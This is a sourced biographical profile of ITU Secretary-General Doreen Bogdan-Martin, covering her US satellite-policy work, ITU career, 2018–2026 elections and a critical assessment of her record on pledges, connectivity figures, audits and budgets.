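# Doreen Bogdan-Martin: from US telecom policy to ITU Secretary-General

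## What is the ITU, and what did Bogdan-Martin do before she stood for office?

Doreen Bogdan-Martin is an American telecommunications official and the Secretary-General of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The ITU is the United Nations agency that coordinates global use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits, sets technical standards for networks and helps developing countries build them. Bogdan-Martin took office on 1 January 2023. She is the first woman to lead the agency and the first American since 1965, according to Communications Daily's *American Bogdan-Martin Elected as First Woman to Lead ITU* (2022). ITU member governments elected her to a second four-year term on 12 November 2026, as reported in The Peninsula's *Bogdan-Martin re-elected ITU chief as deputy’s election heads to third round* (2026).

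Before she was first elected, in 2018, Bogdan-Martin spent four years on staff in the US government and 25 at the ITU. The fullest account of those years is her own, in the CVs she filed with her candidacies.

### What the ITU does

Governments founded the International Telegraph Union in Paris in 1865 to coordinate telegraph traffic between countries. It took its present name in 1934 and became a UN specialized agency in 1947. It now has three Sectors (radiocommunication, standardization and development), each with a bureau of permanent staff and an elected director.

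Radio signals cross borders, so two countries that use the same frequency can interfere with each other's transmissions. Under the ITU Constitution, the union divides the spectrum into bands for different uses and registers the frequencies and orbital positions that countries take up. GAO's *Competition Issues in International Satellite Communications* (1996), a report by the US Congress's auditors, describes the procedure for satellites at the time. A company could not apply to the ITU itself, so its government requested a particular position above the equator at a particular frequency, with enough technical detail for other governments to judge whether the new satellite would interfere with theirs. Those governments had four months to comment. If one of them foresaw interference, the governments concerned usually settled the matter between themselves, and the ITU then entered the assignment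 in its master register. The first government to ask had a presumptive claim to the position, so filing early was valuable.

The Standardization Bureau supports the experts who write technical standards, the agreed specifications that let equipment from different makers work together. The Development Bureau helps countries, mainly poorer ones, with networks, regulation and skills. More than 900 companies, universities and other organisations belonged to the ITU alongside governments when ITU (2022) announced Bogdan-Martin's election. These organisations can help write a Sector's recommendations, but only governments vote at the union's conferences.

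### Who decides

The ITU had 194 Member States in 2026, each with one vote. Their highest meeting is the Plenipotentiary Conference, held every four years. There they set general policy, adopt a strategic plan, fix spending limits and can amend the Constitution. They also elect the Council, the 12-member Radio Regulations Board and five officials: the Secretary-General, a deputy and the directors of the three bureaus. No two of the five may come from the same country. In November 2026 the conference in Doha elected Bogdan-Martin as Secretary-General, Adel Darwish of Bahrain as deputy, and Eric Fournier of France (radiocommunication), Seizo Onoe of Japan (standardization) and Nele Leosk of Estonia (development) as bureau directors, according to *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* (Alexander, 2026), an article by a former US official who worked on Internet governance.

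The Council governs the ITU between conferences, within the powers the conference delegates to it. It consists of 48 Member States and controls the finances of the General Secretariat and the three Sectors.

The Secretary-General directs the General Secretariat, the central office that serves the whole union, and is the ITU's legal representative. The Constitution also makes her responsible for coordinating the union's activities, preparing information for the strategic plan, and using the union's resources economically. She answers to the Council on money and administration, and has no vote on policy. The same electorate chooses her and the bureau directors, and she works with them through a Coordination Committee of the elected officials.

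Anthony Rutkowski, who describes himself as the ITU's de facto historian, wrote in CircleID's *ITU Secretary-General Elect Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2022) that the ITU is a federation of four largely autonomous bodies, and that the Secretary-General runs only one of them. The Secretary-General therefore cannot make a spectrum rule or approve a standard, but Rutkowski added that the holder can still play a "very significant coordination and leadership role" and direct resources to where they are useful. She has a staff, a budget that the Council oversees, and the standing to bring governments and companies together.

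### Satellite policy in Washington, 1989–1993

Bogdan-Martin became interested in the field through a course on international communications policy that she took as a master's student in Washington. Satellite communications especially fascinated her, according to American University's *Changemaking Alumna Elected First Woman to Lead UN Technology Agency* (2022). In 1989 she joined the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the President on telecom policy, as a policy specialist in its Office of International Affairs.

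The CV in ITU's *Candidacy for the Post of Director of the Telecommunication Development Bureau (BDT)* (2018) lists what she did there. She represented the United States on telecom development at the ITU and the Inter-American Telecommunications Commission, and created the first Latin American Telecommunication Summit. She also spoke for the Commerce Department on satellite policy at INTELSAT, and the department gave her a medal "for developing a Separate Satellite Systems policy".

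In the early 1960s, many people thought communications satellites were too risky for a private company to attempt alone, so the United States and other governments built a system jointly. They set up INTELSAT on an interim basis in 1964 and permanently in 1973. By 1996 it had 139 member countries and 24 satellites. Each government named a "signatory", usually a telecom agency or a partly or wholly state-owned company, which paid in according to its use of the satellites and took a matching share of the profits. The American signatory was a private corporation, COMSAT. According to GAO, three agencies together decided how COMSAT should vote: the State Department, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the US industry, and NTIA. NTIA's role explains why Bogdan-Martin, then a young Commerce Department official, was at INTELSAT.

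Separate satellite systems were American-licensed international systems outside INTELSAT, a joint venture whose member countries had agreed to protect it from such rivals. Anyone who wanted to start one had to consult INTELSAT first, so that it could check for technical interference and "significant economic harm" to itself. In 1983 several companies applied to the FCC anyway. President Reagan took their side in a 1984 memorandum, *Presidential Determination No. 85-2* (Reagan Library), finding that separate systems were "required in the national interest".

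The administration's conditions were that the newcomers go through the consultation with INTELSAT and stay off the public telephone network. The FCC turned these into detailed rules in 1985, which its *Satellite Licensing* (1996) later summarised. A company could sell satellite capacity, or lease it for long periods, to customers such as broadcasters or multinationals with private networks. It could not carry ordinary switched calls, because INTELSAT drew its core revenue from them. The commissioners ruled out even a link to the phone network through a customer's office switchboard, according to the text of the 1985 decision on the website of JAXA, the Japanese space agency. The same text shows that they still expected the new systems to cut users' costs and stimulate new services.

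Bogdan-Martin took her first degree in 1988, so her medal must have been for work on a later stage of the policy, not the original. An obvious candidate is the joint announcement by the Commerce and State departments in November 1991 that private satellite operators could carry regular telephone traffic from 1997. The Los Angeles Times (1991) called this something of a compromise between the many US officials who were eager for more competition and the State Department, which feared diplomatic trouble if the United States seemed to be undermining a treaty organisation. The date and the department both fit, but nothing on record ties the medal to that announcement. Her CVs give no date for the award, and a 2022 SpaceNews profile mentioned only a medal for "her work on satellite policy".

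The change was important because it set an end date for INTELSAT's protection. The FCC relaxed the limits in steps, sometimes awkwardly. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner James H. Quello*, Quello welcomed an order that eased them but complained that his colleagues had adopted it without asking for public comment.

By 1996 the results were mixed. GAO found that American satellite companies had become viable competitors in regional television, though INTELSAT still dominated transmission across oceans. In telephone service, where the restrictions had been tightest, competition came mainly from fibre-optic cables, which served 37 countries in 1988 and nearly 100 by 1996. Foreign governments could also keep out American satellites, whatever Washington allowed. According to the FCC, 71 percent of INTELSAT's signatories were also the regulators who decided which satellite systems could enter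 their markets, so they ruled on their own competitors. Bogdan-Martin would spend most of the next 14 years on how governments should regulate telecoms, particularly in developing countries.

### The Development Bureau, 1993–2008

She went to Geneva in 1993 on what SpaceNews described as a one-year secondment to the Development Bureau. She was there to help prepare the first World Telecommunication Development Conference, which met in Buenos Aires in 1994. She developed the programme, then reviewed and coordinated the contributions for it. She stayed on when the secondment ended. Some accounts, including American University's, give 1994 as the year she joined the ITU, probably because her regular employment began then.

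As a policy analyst from 1994 to 1997, she managed the bureau's programme on policy, strategies and financing. She contributed to a study of trade in services for Africa and revised three regional policy texts, the "Americas Blue Book", the "African Green Paper" and the "Arab Book". As a regulatory officer from 1997 to 2003, she organised workshops, co-wrote a case study of regulation in Brazil, and helped write the bureau's annual report, *Trends in Telecommunication Reform*.

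In 2003 she took charge of the Regulatory Reform Unit. The job was part teaching and part management. Her unit trained regulators and supplied them with practical tools, while she set its yearly objectives and worked out the budget it needed. She also oversaw a project to harmonise telecom policy and regulation across two West African blocs, ECOWAS and UEMOA. In 2007 she moved up to head the Regulatory and Market Environment Division, where she advised the bureau's director and the governments of developing countries on regulatory reform, economics and finance. (Some biographies put this promotion in 2005. All three of her CVs have 2007.)

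Her largest claims from this period concern the Global Symposium for Regulators and the ICT Regulatory Survey. The symposium brings together national telecom regulators, and she called it the only worldwide gathering of its kind. The survey collects data on countries' telecom regulation and markets. The ITU put the results online through a portal called ICT-Eye, so regulators drafting rules can look up what other countries have done. She also managed a project to build a consolidated database for the bureau's statistics.

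In 2018 she described herself as "principal architect and director" of the symposium, and she used the same words in ITU's *Candidacy for the Post of Secretary-General* (2021). In ITU's *Candidacy for the Post of Secretary-General* (2025) she called herself only its director, though she still took credit for creating the survey. The change may mean little, since the later CV is much briefer about her staff years. The only evidence for her role in creating the symposium and the survey is her own word, in documents she wrote to win votes.

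### Strategic Planning and Membership, 2008–2018

In 2008 she moved from the Development Bureau to the General Secretariat as Chief of Strategic Planning and Membership. She held the post for ten years, overseeing six division managers and up to 80 staff. Her department handled relations with the ITU's members, public communications and dealings with the rest of the UN, and it drafted the strategic and operational plans. She was also principal adviser to the Secretary-General, who in her last years there was Houlin Zhao of China.

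Much of the work was running meetings. She served as secretary to the Plenipotentiary Conference and the Council, the two bodies that govern the ITU, so she knew both from the inside well before she needed their support. She chaired the group that prepared the Plenipotentiary Conference, managed each meeting's documents and decisions, and oversaw how the ITU carried those decisions out.

Her 2018 CV lists the World Conference on International Telecommunications among her meetings. This conference deals with the International Telecommunication Regulations, a treaty that binds all Member States. Governments negotiate and vote on the text, and the secretariat organises the conference. Bogdan-Martin took no position on the treaty in any of her CVs, and managing the conference is not evidence that she held one.

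The Broadband Commission for Sustainable Development, which also dates from these years, advocates for affordable broadband but has no authority over networks. In 2018 it had 60 commissioners from the upper levels of government, industry and the UN. It makes its case through an annual report, *The State of Broadband*, and through working groups on topics such as financing, education, health and gender. Bogdan-Martin wrote in 2018 that she had launched it "under the Secretary-General's leadership" and was its coordinator. In 2021 she was described as "instrumental in creating" it and as its executive director. The two accounts are compatible, since both describe a senior aide who set up a body under her chief's authority and then ran it day to day.

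She also credited herself with establishing the ITU's New York office, which represented the Geneva-based agency at UN headquarters. She oversaw the coordination of UN affairs more widely, and she said her aim was to place the ITU at the centre of the digital side of sustainable development. She sat for the ITU on the UN's High-Level Committee on Programmes, which reports to the board where the heads of UN agencies meet.

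She also took on smaller projects during the decade, launching Equals, a partnership to bring more women into technology, and chairing the ITU's Gender Task Force. In 2015 she directed the agency's first global youth summit, which 700 people attended in person and 3,000 joined remotely.

Some of what she wrote about the department cannot be checked. For example, she said she "transformed" the ITU's public profile but offered no measure of the change. Her long experience of the organisation is less in doubt. Rutkowski, writing from outside the ITU, compared her with Gerry Gross, an American whom Member States elected to lead it in 1959, because both had learned a complicated institution by working in it for years. In 2018 the United States nominated her to direct the Development Bureau, where she had spent 14 of her 25 years at the ITU.

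## How did she win three ITU elections?

Only a government can nominate a candidate for one of the ITU's five elected posts. Nominations for the 2026 elections opened about a year ahead (ITU, 2025). A government replies to the ITU's invitation with a letter of nomination, the candidate's CV and a statement of what the candidate would do in office. The ITU then circulates these papers to all Member States as a conference document. In November 2025, Bogdan-Martin, as Secretary-General, signed the cover note that sent her own candidacy to Member States.

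Member States vote by secret ballot at the Plenipotentiary Conference, and they vote again if no candidate wins a majority. Bogdan-Martin won each of her elections in the first round. The Peninsula reported that the 2026 contest to be her deputy went to a third round.

| Date | Place | Post | Opponents | Votes for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2018 | Dubai | Director, Development Bureau | Two other candidates | Majority on the first ballot |
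| 29 September 2022 | Bucharest | Secretary-General | Rashid Ismailov (Russia), 25 votes | 139 of 172 |
| 12 November 2026 | Doha | Secretary-General | None | 164 of 173 |

### Dubai, 2018: a return for the United States

When the United States nominated Bogdan-Martin for the Development Bureau, it had not run a candidate for any full-time elected post at the ITU in 24 years. Americans had often held one of the elected posts from 1950 onwards, and an American ran the ITU's radio work from 1966 to 1994, according to National Law Review (2019). In 1994 a new US candidate for the radio post lost.

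Her old agency made the case for her on International Women's Day, 8 March 2018. In NTIA's *Electing Doreen Bogdan-Martin Would Be a Historic Step Forward for the ITU* (2018), officials pointed out that the union had not elected a woman to any of its five top posts in 153 years. They also argued from national interest. The ITU's work on spectrum and satellite orbits affects American space and security policy, and Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had made space a priority. That was a better argument for having an American among the five officials than for having one in this particular post, since the Development Bureau does not handle frequencies or orbits. David Redl, the head of NTIA, said after the vote that Americans would now have a say at the top of the ITU again after thirty years without one, as reported by Eggerton, in *ITU Elects NTIA Vet as First Woman Director*. (Redl was rounding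 up.)

Secretary of State Mike Pompeo and FCC chairman Ajit Pai also endorsed her. Pompeo called her "a true leader and professional" and cited her 25 years of work on access to technology. Campaigning under the slogan "Sustainable Digital Development for All", she said the bureau should help governments build technology into their national plans, with more attention to skills, and redouble its efforts to reach the 3.9 billion people who were still offline.

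Member States elected her on the first ballot of a three-way race, according to *Doreen Bogdan-Martin, KD2JTX, Elected as ITU Telecommunication Development Director* (2018), published by ARRL, the American association of radio amateurs, to which she belongs. Neither ARRL nor Eggerton named the other two candidates or gave the vote count, but a first-ballot win means she received more than half the votes.

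She thus became the first woman to win any of the five posts. She remained the only one until November 2026.

### Bucharest, 2022: against a Russian candidate

The Biden administration nominated her for Secretary-General, and the ITU circulated her papers in September 2021, a year before the vote. Her only opponent was Rashid Ismailov, a former Russian deputy telecoms minister.

Her programme was mostly about connecting people and running the ITU better. She promised to work for "safe, inclusive and affordable access to the internet for all by 2030", when by her estimate 3.7 billion people were offline. All three bureaus had a part in this, through shared radio spectrum, common standards and regulation that attracts investment and keeps markets competitive. She wanted the ITU to become an authority on new technologies such as 6G. She also called the Covid-19 pandemic a wake-up call and proposed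 a crisis team to plan for future emergencies.

The rest of her proposals concerned management. The bureaus would share more of their internal systems and follow common procedures for meetings. The regional offices would get a fairer distribution of resources and duplicate less of each other's work. She promised clear, measurable results, stronger financial controls and "an uncompromising focus on integrity, respect, and impartiality". In a candidate questionnaire quoted in RCR Wireless' *Bogdan-Martin elected to lead ITU*, she wrote that the ITU "must evolve and sometimes break from old ways".

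Ismailov's position is harder to set out fairly. SpaceNews wrote that he had "previously called for more internet regulation", but this brief summary of an earlier view is a poor guide to what he offered voters in 2022. It does explain why many people saw the election as a contest over who should run the Internet.

#### The argument over the Internet

No single body runs the Internet. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates the domain name system, which lets people type a website's name instead of a numerical address. Other organisations write the technical standards. Companies, engineers, civil society groups and governments share this work under what is known as the multistakeholder model. Only governments vote at the ITU, so moving Internet decisions there would shift power to them from the other groups.

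The United States and its allies wanted to keep the existing model, while Russia and China favoured "top-down government control", according to Alexander, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank. This is how one side describes the dispute, and Alexander has a stake in that account because she was the senior career official in charge of the US government's long withdrawal from its oversight of ICANN.

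Alexander acknowledges the other side's complaint that the US government "controlled" the Internet. The complaint had some basis, because ICANN worked under a contract with Washington. The United States let that contract expire in 2016 and handed oversight to the wider Internet community. She thinks this left the complaint with little force. The change did not settle how much the ITU itself should do.

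Within the ITU, the quarrel centres on the International Telecommunication Regulations, the treaty on cross-border telecom services. Governments split over Internet-related provisions when they renegotiated it in 2012, and have argued since about whether to do so again.

In her written programme, Bogdan-Martin took no position on any of this. She wrote about bringing civil society and young people into the ITU's plans and working with companies and standards bodies, which fits the multistakeholder model. But she also proposed a more ambitious ITU, so a government that wanted the ITU to have a larger role could have found little to object to.

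#### Why was the margin so wide?

On 29 September 2022 she won 139 of the 172 votes cast, Ismailov won 25, and eight went to neither. The vote was secret, so nobody can be certain what decided it, but some explanations fit the evidence better than others.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine seven months earlier probably did the most to widen the margin. Four years later, in November 2026, Russia again missed out on senior ITU posts, according to *Russia Loses UN Telecoms Agency Leadership Vote* (2026), a Reuters report in The Moscow Times. Diplomats described Moscow's campaign as an attempt to reduce its isolation over the war and gain more control over digital technology. Alexander also attributes the 2026 defeats to the invasion.

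The dispute over the Internet seems to have mattered less to most voters than to the US and Russian governments. Alexander puts China on the same side as Russia, so if Member States had mainly been voting against government control, China should have lost support too. Yet they elected Houlin Zhao of China as Secretary-General in 2014, re-elected him in 2018, and gave China seats on both the Council and the Radio Regulations Board in 2026. The comparison is rough, because a seat on the 48-member Council is much easier to win than the top job, and governments had other reasons to vote for Zhao. But it suggests that Ismailov was hurt more by being Russia's candidate in 2022 than by his views on the Internet.

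The same electorate had already given her a majority in 2018, more than three years before Russia's invasion of Ukraine. By 2022 she had also run the Development Bureau for almost four years, which brought her into regular contact with the governments of developing countries. Before that, she had spent a decade organising the meetings at which delegates now voted for her. The best guess is that her standing inside the ITU could have won her the election by itself, and that the war turned it into a landslide.

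#### First woman, but not first American

The result made her the first woman to lead the ITU in its 157-year history. An American had already been Secretary-General from 1960 to 1965 (National Law Review), but some reports mistakenly call her the first American in the post. Neenan (2026), for example, wrote in *Bogdan-Martin Re-Elected to Lead ITU* that she became "the first American and first woman to hold the position" in 2023.

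### Doha, 2026: no opponent

Administrations of both American parties have backed her. The first Trump administration nominated her in 2018, the Biden administration nominated her again, and the second Trump administration nominated her for re-election on 10 November 2025.

The two nominations for Secretary-General differ in emphasis. Antony Blinken, Biden's Secretary of State, wrote in his letter that Bogdan-Martin "has devoted her career to the ITU". He praised her work on digital divides, accountability, school connectivity and youth engagement, and her grasp of spectrum management and of the need for networks that work together. Marco Rubio's letter went to the ITU with a diplomatic note from the US mission in Geneva, which sets out the administration's case. The note also begins with digital divides, then covers global technical standards, better oversight, more partnerships with the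 private sector and "secure digital connectivity", but it does not mention young people or schools.

This is partly because it was her second candidacy, and by 2025 the government could point to what the ITU had done under her. The emphasis on security and business also suits the administration that wrote the note. In it, the mission also asked for votes for the US seat on the Council and reminded other governments that the United States supports the ITU financially.

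Her own programme shifted in a similar direction. Universal connectivity still came first in the candidacy papers that the ITU published, but they had much more about security and resilience, from submarine cables to satellites. She proposed new ways of financing networks and wider access to computing power. She also promised to cement the ITU's role as "a trusted multistakeholder convener". Her 2021 programme had similarly described the ITU's ability to bring together stakeholders from around the world. Both descriptions present the ITU as a place where different groups meet, but leave open who should decide.

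Bogdan-Martin ran unopposed for her second term, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*. On 12 November 2026 she received 164 of the 173 votes cast, with 83 needed for a majority, according to Gulf Times' *ITU Secretary-General reelected for second term* (2026). If 83 was just over half of the valid votes, then only 164 or 165 ballots were valid, and at least eight of the nine delegations that did not vote for her must have abstained or cast invalid ballots. An uncontested election is a weak test of support, but the fact that no government thought a challenge worthwhile is some evidence of it.

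Her new term runs from 1 January 2027 to the end of 2030. She told reporters in Doha that her priorities were to connect the two billion people still offline, promote safe and resilient innovation, and keep making the ITU more agile.

#### The rest of the team

Nele Leosk of Estonia unexpectedly beat the incumbent, Cosmas Zavazava of Zimbabwe, in the election to lead the Development Bureau, which Bogdan-Martin used to run. Leosk became the second woman to win one of the five top jobs, and Zavazava's defeat left Africa without any of them.

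Alexander welcomed the outcome because it left "democratic nations in control of ITU leadership". That description is loose, since the deputy head comes from Bahrain, a monarchy. She more accurately observes that Europe and the Trump administration worked together at the ITU while their relations were strained elsewhere. The United States also won seats on the Council and on the Radio Regulations Board, which interprets the treaty rules on spectrum and orbits and settles disputes about them.

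#### What did Doha decide about the Internet?

The argument over the ITU's role continued after the elections. Two days before the conference opened, a group of African countries proposed changes to Resolution 146, which sets out how the ITU reviews the International Telecommunication Regulations. An expert group had already completed one review, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*. Some governments wanted to reopen negotiations on the treaty, while others wanted to stop reviewing it. Other proposals covered domain name system security, Internet identifiers and what networks pay to connect with each other.

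The Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the multistakeholder model, opposed new treaty talks and any wider ITU role in the Internet's architecture. Its *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) argued that existing bodies already do this work well and that a larger role for the ITU could fragment the Internet. The paper added that the UN General Assembly had recently reaffirmed the multistakeholder model and made the Internet Governance Forum, where all these groups meet, a permanent body. The question for Doha was whether the ITU's resolutions would also reaffirm that model.

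The public does not yet know what became of the Internet proposals. The conference closed on 27 November, and 158 of the 179 Member States taking part signed the Final Acts, the formal record of what it agreed. The ITU's closing announcement does not explain the proposals' fate, and only authorised users can open the provisional Final Acts, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. The priorities Gibson (2026) lists in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* include AI, sturdier networks, affordable access, disaster communications and radio spectrum for lunar missions, but not Internet governance.

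Alexander wrote that open battles over the subject "appear to be fading", but her article came out on 20 November, a week before the conference ended. The silence since then is equally consistent with her being right, with a compromise nobody wanted to advertise, or with a decision to postpone the question until the next conference in 2030.

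## What did she do as bureau director and as Secretary-General?

Bogdan-Martin took over the Development Bureau in January 2019. In the candidacy papers that the ITU circulated before her election, she had promised more partnerships, stronger regional offices, better training and data, and tighter control of projects. In 2021, she made a second set of promises that extended much of this to the whole ITU.

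### The Development Bureau, 2019–2022

Her main management reform was results-based management, in which managers decide in advance what a project should achieve and how they will measure it, then report on the results. By her own account, in papers the ITU circulated in 2021, she trained staff in the method, set performance indicators and built dashboards to track progress in real time. A new Projects Board reviewed proposals before work started and oversaw a portfolio of more than 70 projects. Eighty staff earned a certificate in project management. ITU's *BDT Director's Corner (2019-2022)* credits her with the same reforms, but it is the bureau's own page about its director.

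All of this is procedure, and she did not say what countries gained from it. In *The Fifteenth Report of the Independent Management Advisory Committee (IMAC)* (2026), six outside experts who advise the ITU Council wrote that most ITU indicators still counted activities such as outreach instead of results. They were judging the whole organisation three years after she left the bureau, so the reform had made limited progress elsewhere.

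She also hired consultants to help review the regional offices and align them more closely with UN teams in each country. The UK's National Audit Office, which audits the ITU, visited the Asia-Pacific office while examining the 2024 accounts. The auditors found that regional offices produced no formal workplans with objectives and measures, and that the ITU had not systematically assessed the risk of fraud, despite past trouble in the Asia-Pacific office (ITU, 2025). By then Cosmas Zavazava had run the bureau for two years, so he and Bogdan-Martin share responsibility for these gaps.

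Member States ordered another review of the regional offices, which was still going on in spring 2026. Zavazava told governments that wanted more done locally that managers in the regions already ran the national and regional projects.

The Covid-19 pandemic began in her second year as director. Her bureau set up the Global Network Resiliency Platform, or REG4COVID, which collected the measures countries were taking to keep people connected, so that regulators could look up what others had tried. She also launched a similar collection of cybersecurity resources and, with donor countries, Connect2Recover, a programme to make connections more reliable during the recovery. REG4COVID was cheap and quick to set up, and it suited an agency that can share information but cannot add capacity to anyone's network. It is unclear how much regulators used it, since she gave no figures.

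In 2021 she counted more than 50 new partnership agreements from 2019 and 2020 with companies, development banks and donors, "resulting in yearly commitments of almost USD 15 million". That is an average of less than $300,000 a year per agreement. The CV that the ITU circulated in 2025 described the same agreements as "generating nearly USD 15 million annually". This sounds like money received, so the earlier wording is safer.

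The best known of her joint projects is Giga, which aims to connect every school in the world to the Internet. The Broadband Commission's *Ms. Doreen Bogdan-Martin* credits her with starting the ITU's collaboration with UNICEF on it. As Secretary-General she opened Giga centres in Geneva and Barcelona, and a Giga Learning Hub now offers training through the ITU's online academy. In 2025 she claimed that Giga had connected schools in more than 40 countries, but elsewhere in the same papers she wrote only of "efforts" in those countries. She didn't give the number of schools in either case, and the number of countries doesn't show how many schools were connected.

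### Partner2Connect

In November 2025, Bogdan-Martin said she had mobilised more than $80 billion through Partner2Connect, a scheme the ITU launched in September 2021 while she was running its Development Bureau. This is the largest figure in her record, but it is a total of pledges, not money that the ITU received or that anyone has necessarily spent.

Broadly, a government, company, development bank or charity makes a pledge by telling the ITU what it intends to do to extend Internet access or use. Pledges can be for networks, skills or new services, and some carry no sum of money. Existing projects count as well as new ones, according to ICTbusiness.biz's *Over $82 Billion Pledged to ITU's Partner2Connect Coalition*. The ITU adds up the estimated value of the pledges and runs the platform that tracks them, while those who made them do the work and send in updates. When ITU (2026) announced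 in July that the total had passed $100 billion, it mentioned no outside auditor.

Because existing projects count, "mobilised" is too strong a word for some of the money. Some of it would have been spent anyway.

The total is also sensitive to a few very large pledges. At the end of 2025 it stood at just over $80 billion from 1,051 pledges, according to ITU's *Year in review 2025*. By July 2026 it was an estimated $121 billion from 1,089, so 38 more pledges had added about $40 billion. Two of the pledges announced that week could account for nearly all of it:

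- The Asian Development Bank aims to attract $20 billion of public and private investment by 2035 for networks across Asia and the Pacific.
- Microsoft plans to invest about $18 billion in Australia by 2029, in AI and cloud infrastructure, security and training.

If the ITU counted the Asian Development Bank's figure and Microsoft's Australian spending in full, everything else came to about $83 billion, and the scheme would have missed its $100 billion goal without them. The bank's figure is a target that depends on other investors. Microsoft's Australian spending will do little for people who are offline, most of whom live in poorer countries. A smaller part of Microsoft's pledge, to connect more than 450 rural and underserved community hubs in Kenya by satellite, fits the scheme's purpose much better.

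The ITU did not say how much of the pledged money had been spent or how many people had been connected. It said that projects were under way in more than 190 countries and that it would now focus more on carrying them out and monitoring them. Bogdan-Martin called the milestone "a landmark achievement". Zavazava was more guarded, saying it was time to turn the pledges into projects. Even if every pledge is kept, the $121 billion would cover less than 5 percent of the $2.6 trillion to $2.8 trillion that the ITU thinks universal access by 2030 could require.

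### How many people are still offline?

In 2018 Bogdan-Martin put the number of people offline at 3.9 billion, or 51 percent of a world population of about 7.7 billion. The ITU estimates that 26 percent were offline in 2025, or 2.1 billion of about 8.2 billion people. The share of people offline therefore roughly halved in seven years, and the number fell by 1.8 billion while the population grew by half a billion.

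Some of that fall may reflect revisions to the ITU's estimates rather than new connections. The ITU first estimated that 5.5 billion people, or 68 percent of the world's population, were online in 2024, as IT-Online reported. A year later, ITU (2025) raised the 2024 figure by 300 million, to 5.8 billion. It also put the number online in 2025 at 6 billion, which ITU (2026) has since revised to 6.1 billion.

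Bogdan-Martin's figures have the same problem. She put the number of people offline at 3.7 billion in September 2021, and at 2.7 billion in a statement on the Broadband Commission's page about her as Secretary-General. The online population grew by about 240 million in 2025. At that rate it would take about four years for a billion people to come online, so most of the drop in her figures must reflect newer estimates. The 3.9 billion figure for 2018 is an original estimate, while the 2.1 billion figure is a revised one. If the 2018 figure was too high in the same way, the number of people offline fell by less than 1.8 billion.

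Very little of the growth in internet use can be credited to her. Companies build the networks, governments license them, and people buy phones when they can afford to. The online population was growing long before she took office. Even if her bureau's partnerships had brought in $15 million every year from 2019 to 2025, and all of it had gone to connecting people, that would be about six cents for each of the 1.8 billion people who came online. She may have had more influence through advice to regulators and the investors she brought in, but there is no good way to separate that from other causes.

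Her 2021 goal was internet access for everyone by 2030. In November 2026 the ITU estimated that 76 percent of people were online, up two percentage points in a year, with 2 billion still offline. At that pace, 84 percent would be online in 2030.

### Oversight and audits since 2023

As Secretary-General she has had more direct control over how the ITU is run. She promised stronger controls in 2021 and has since set up an Oversight Unit, which covers internal audit, investigations and a new evaluation function. She also created the post of ombudsman, to whom staff can take disputes in confidence.

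The ITU's advisory committee welcomed the new structure but criticized its output. Internal auditors finished only four assurance reports in 2025, repeatedly carried plans over from one year to the next, and gave too little attention to cybersecurity. The number of cases before investigators rose from 37 to 76, which could reflect more misconduct or just more reporting. The committee was concerned that a high proportion of fully investigated allegations proved unsubstantiated. The president of the Staff Council, which represents employees, suggested that the new oversight function might itself explain the rise in cases, according to ITU's *Report by the Chair of the Standing Committee on Administration and Management* (2026).

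In November 2025, Bogdan-Martin listed the ombudsman among her successes. The ombudsman, whom the ITU shares with the World Intellectual Property Organization, started work in January 2026, so it is too early to say much about the results.

Her claim to have restored timely external audits is better supported. ITU's *External Audit reports* shows that the audit of the 2022 accounts reached the Council only in 2024. In May of that year, the auditors could still give the Council only a report on the unaudited 2023 accounts (ITU, 2024). They had finished auditing the 2024 accounts by May 2025, and ITU posted the audit of the 2025 accounts on 15 June 2026, although only authorised users can open it (ITU, 2026).

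The auditors gave the 2024 accounts a clean opinion but were less happy with how the ITU followed up earlier criticism. They had inherited 121 open recommendations from their predecessors. In May 2024 Bogdan-Martin ordered a review of outstanding recommendations, which the auditors welcomed. Her 2025 CV lists a compliance dashboard among her achievements. The compliance dashboard used to track such recommendations left out earlier special reports on fraud and the regional offices.

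The advisory committee and Ernst & Young, which ITU management had hired to review risk, reached much the same conclusion, that the ITU had risk policies but was not putting them into practice. Bogdan-Martin largely accepted this and told the committee that the ITU now needed stronger systems for risk, accountability and internal control. The committee also recognised "substantial progress" under her in financial management, procurement and stability.

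### Savings, losses and staff

Alexander credits Bogdan-Martin with a budget surplus, which she attributes to tighter spending and to savings from AI in translation. The ITU finished 2025 with a surplus of between CHF 10 million and CHF 11 million, though its papers gave more than one total and Council members asked which was right. But according to the advisory committee, the surplus came mainly from delayed recruitment and postponed work, not lasting gains in efficiency. One government asked how much of the saving was structural, and the minutes record no figure in reply.

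In 2024 the ITU spent CHF 5.7 million less than it took in under its regular budget, but its full accounts, which include items such as falls in the value of assets, showed a deficit of CHF 27.9 million. The largest of these items came from a new headquarters building in Geneva, which the ITU had begun planning before Bogdan-Martin took office. It ended the original project that year and wrote off CHF 22.2 million. The ITU's auditors thought its review of the lessons learned was not independent enough and did not fully address oversight failures that, if caught earlier, could have reduced the loss. The ITU responded with a smaller project that has a risk register and an advisory group of governments. In May 2026 Council members welcomed the news that it was on schedule and within budget.

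The biggest financial risk, which is older still, is the health insurance the ITU owes current and future retirees. At the end of 2024 this liability was CHF 415.8 million, most of it unfunded, and the ITU's assets were worth only half its total liabilities. The health insurance liability fell by CHF 37 million in 2025, largely because the financial assumptions used to calculate it improved. Governments have kept the basic unit of their contributions at CHF 318,000 since 2006, so inflation reduces what the ITU can do.

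#### Translation and jobs

The 2026–2027 budget requires a further CHF 6 million of savings, about 2 percent. By May 2026, cuts to travel and outside contracts had achieved half of these savings. Officials expected some of the rest to come from automation, including AI tools for translation and interpreting.

Council members liked the idea, but asked who would check the quality and whether the savings would exceed the cost of the tools. Officials promised to report on the costs later and gave no figure for what AI had saved so far. Alexander may be right that it has saved money, but nobody outside the ITU can tell how much. Officials were also inconsistent about jobs. One said AI would help "streamline staff numbers". The Deputy Secretary-General said it was making translators more productive, not reducing their number, but later in the same session said it was already reducing the use of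 human resources in translation and captioning.

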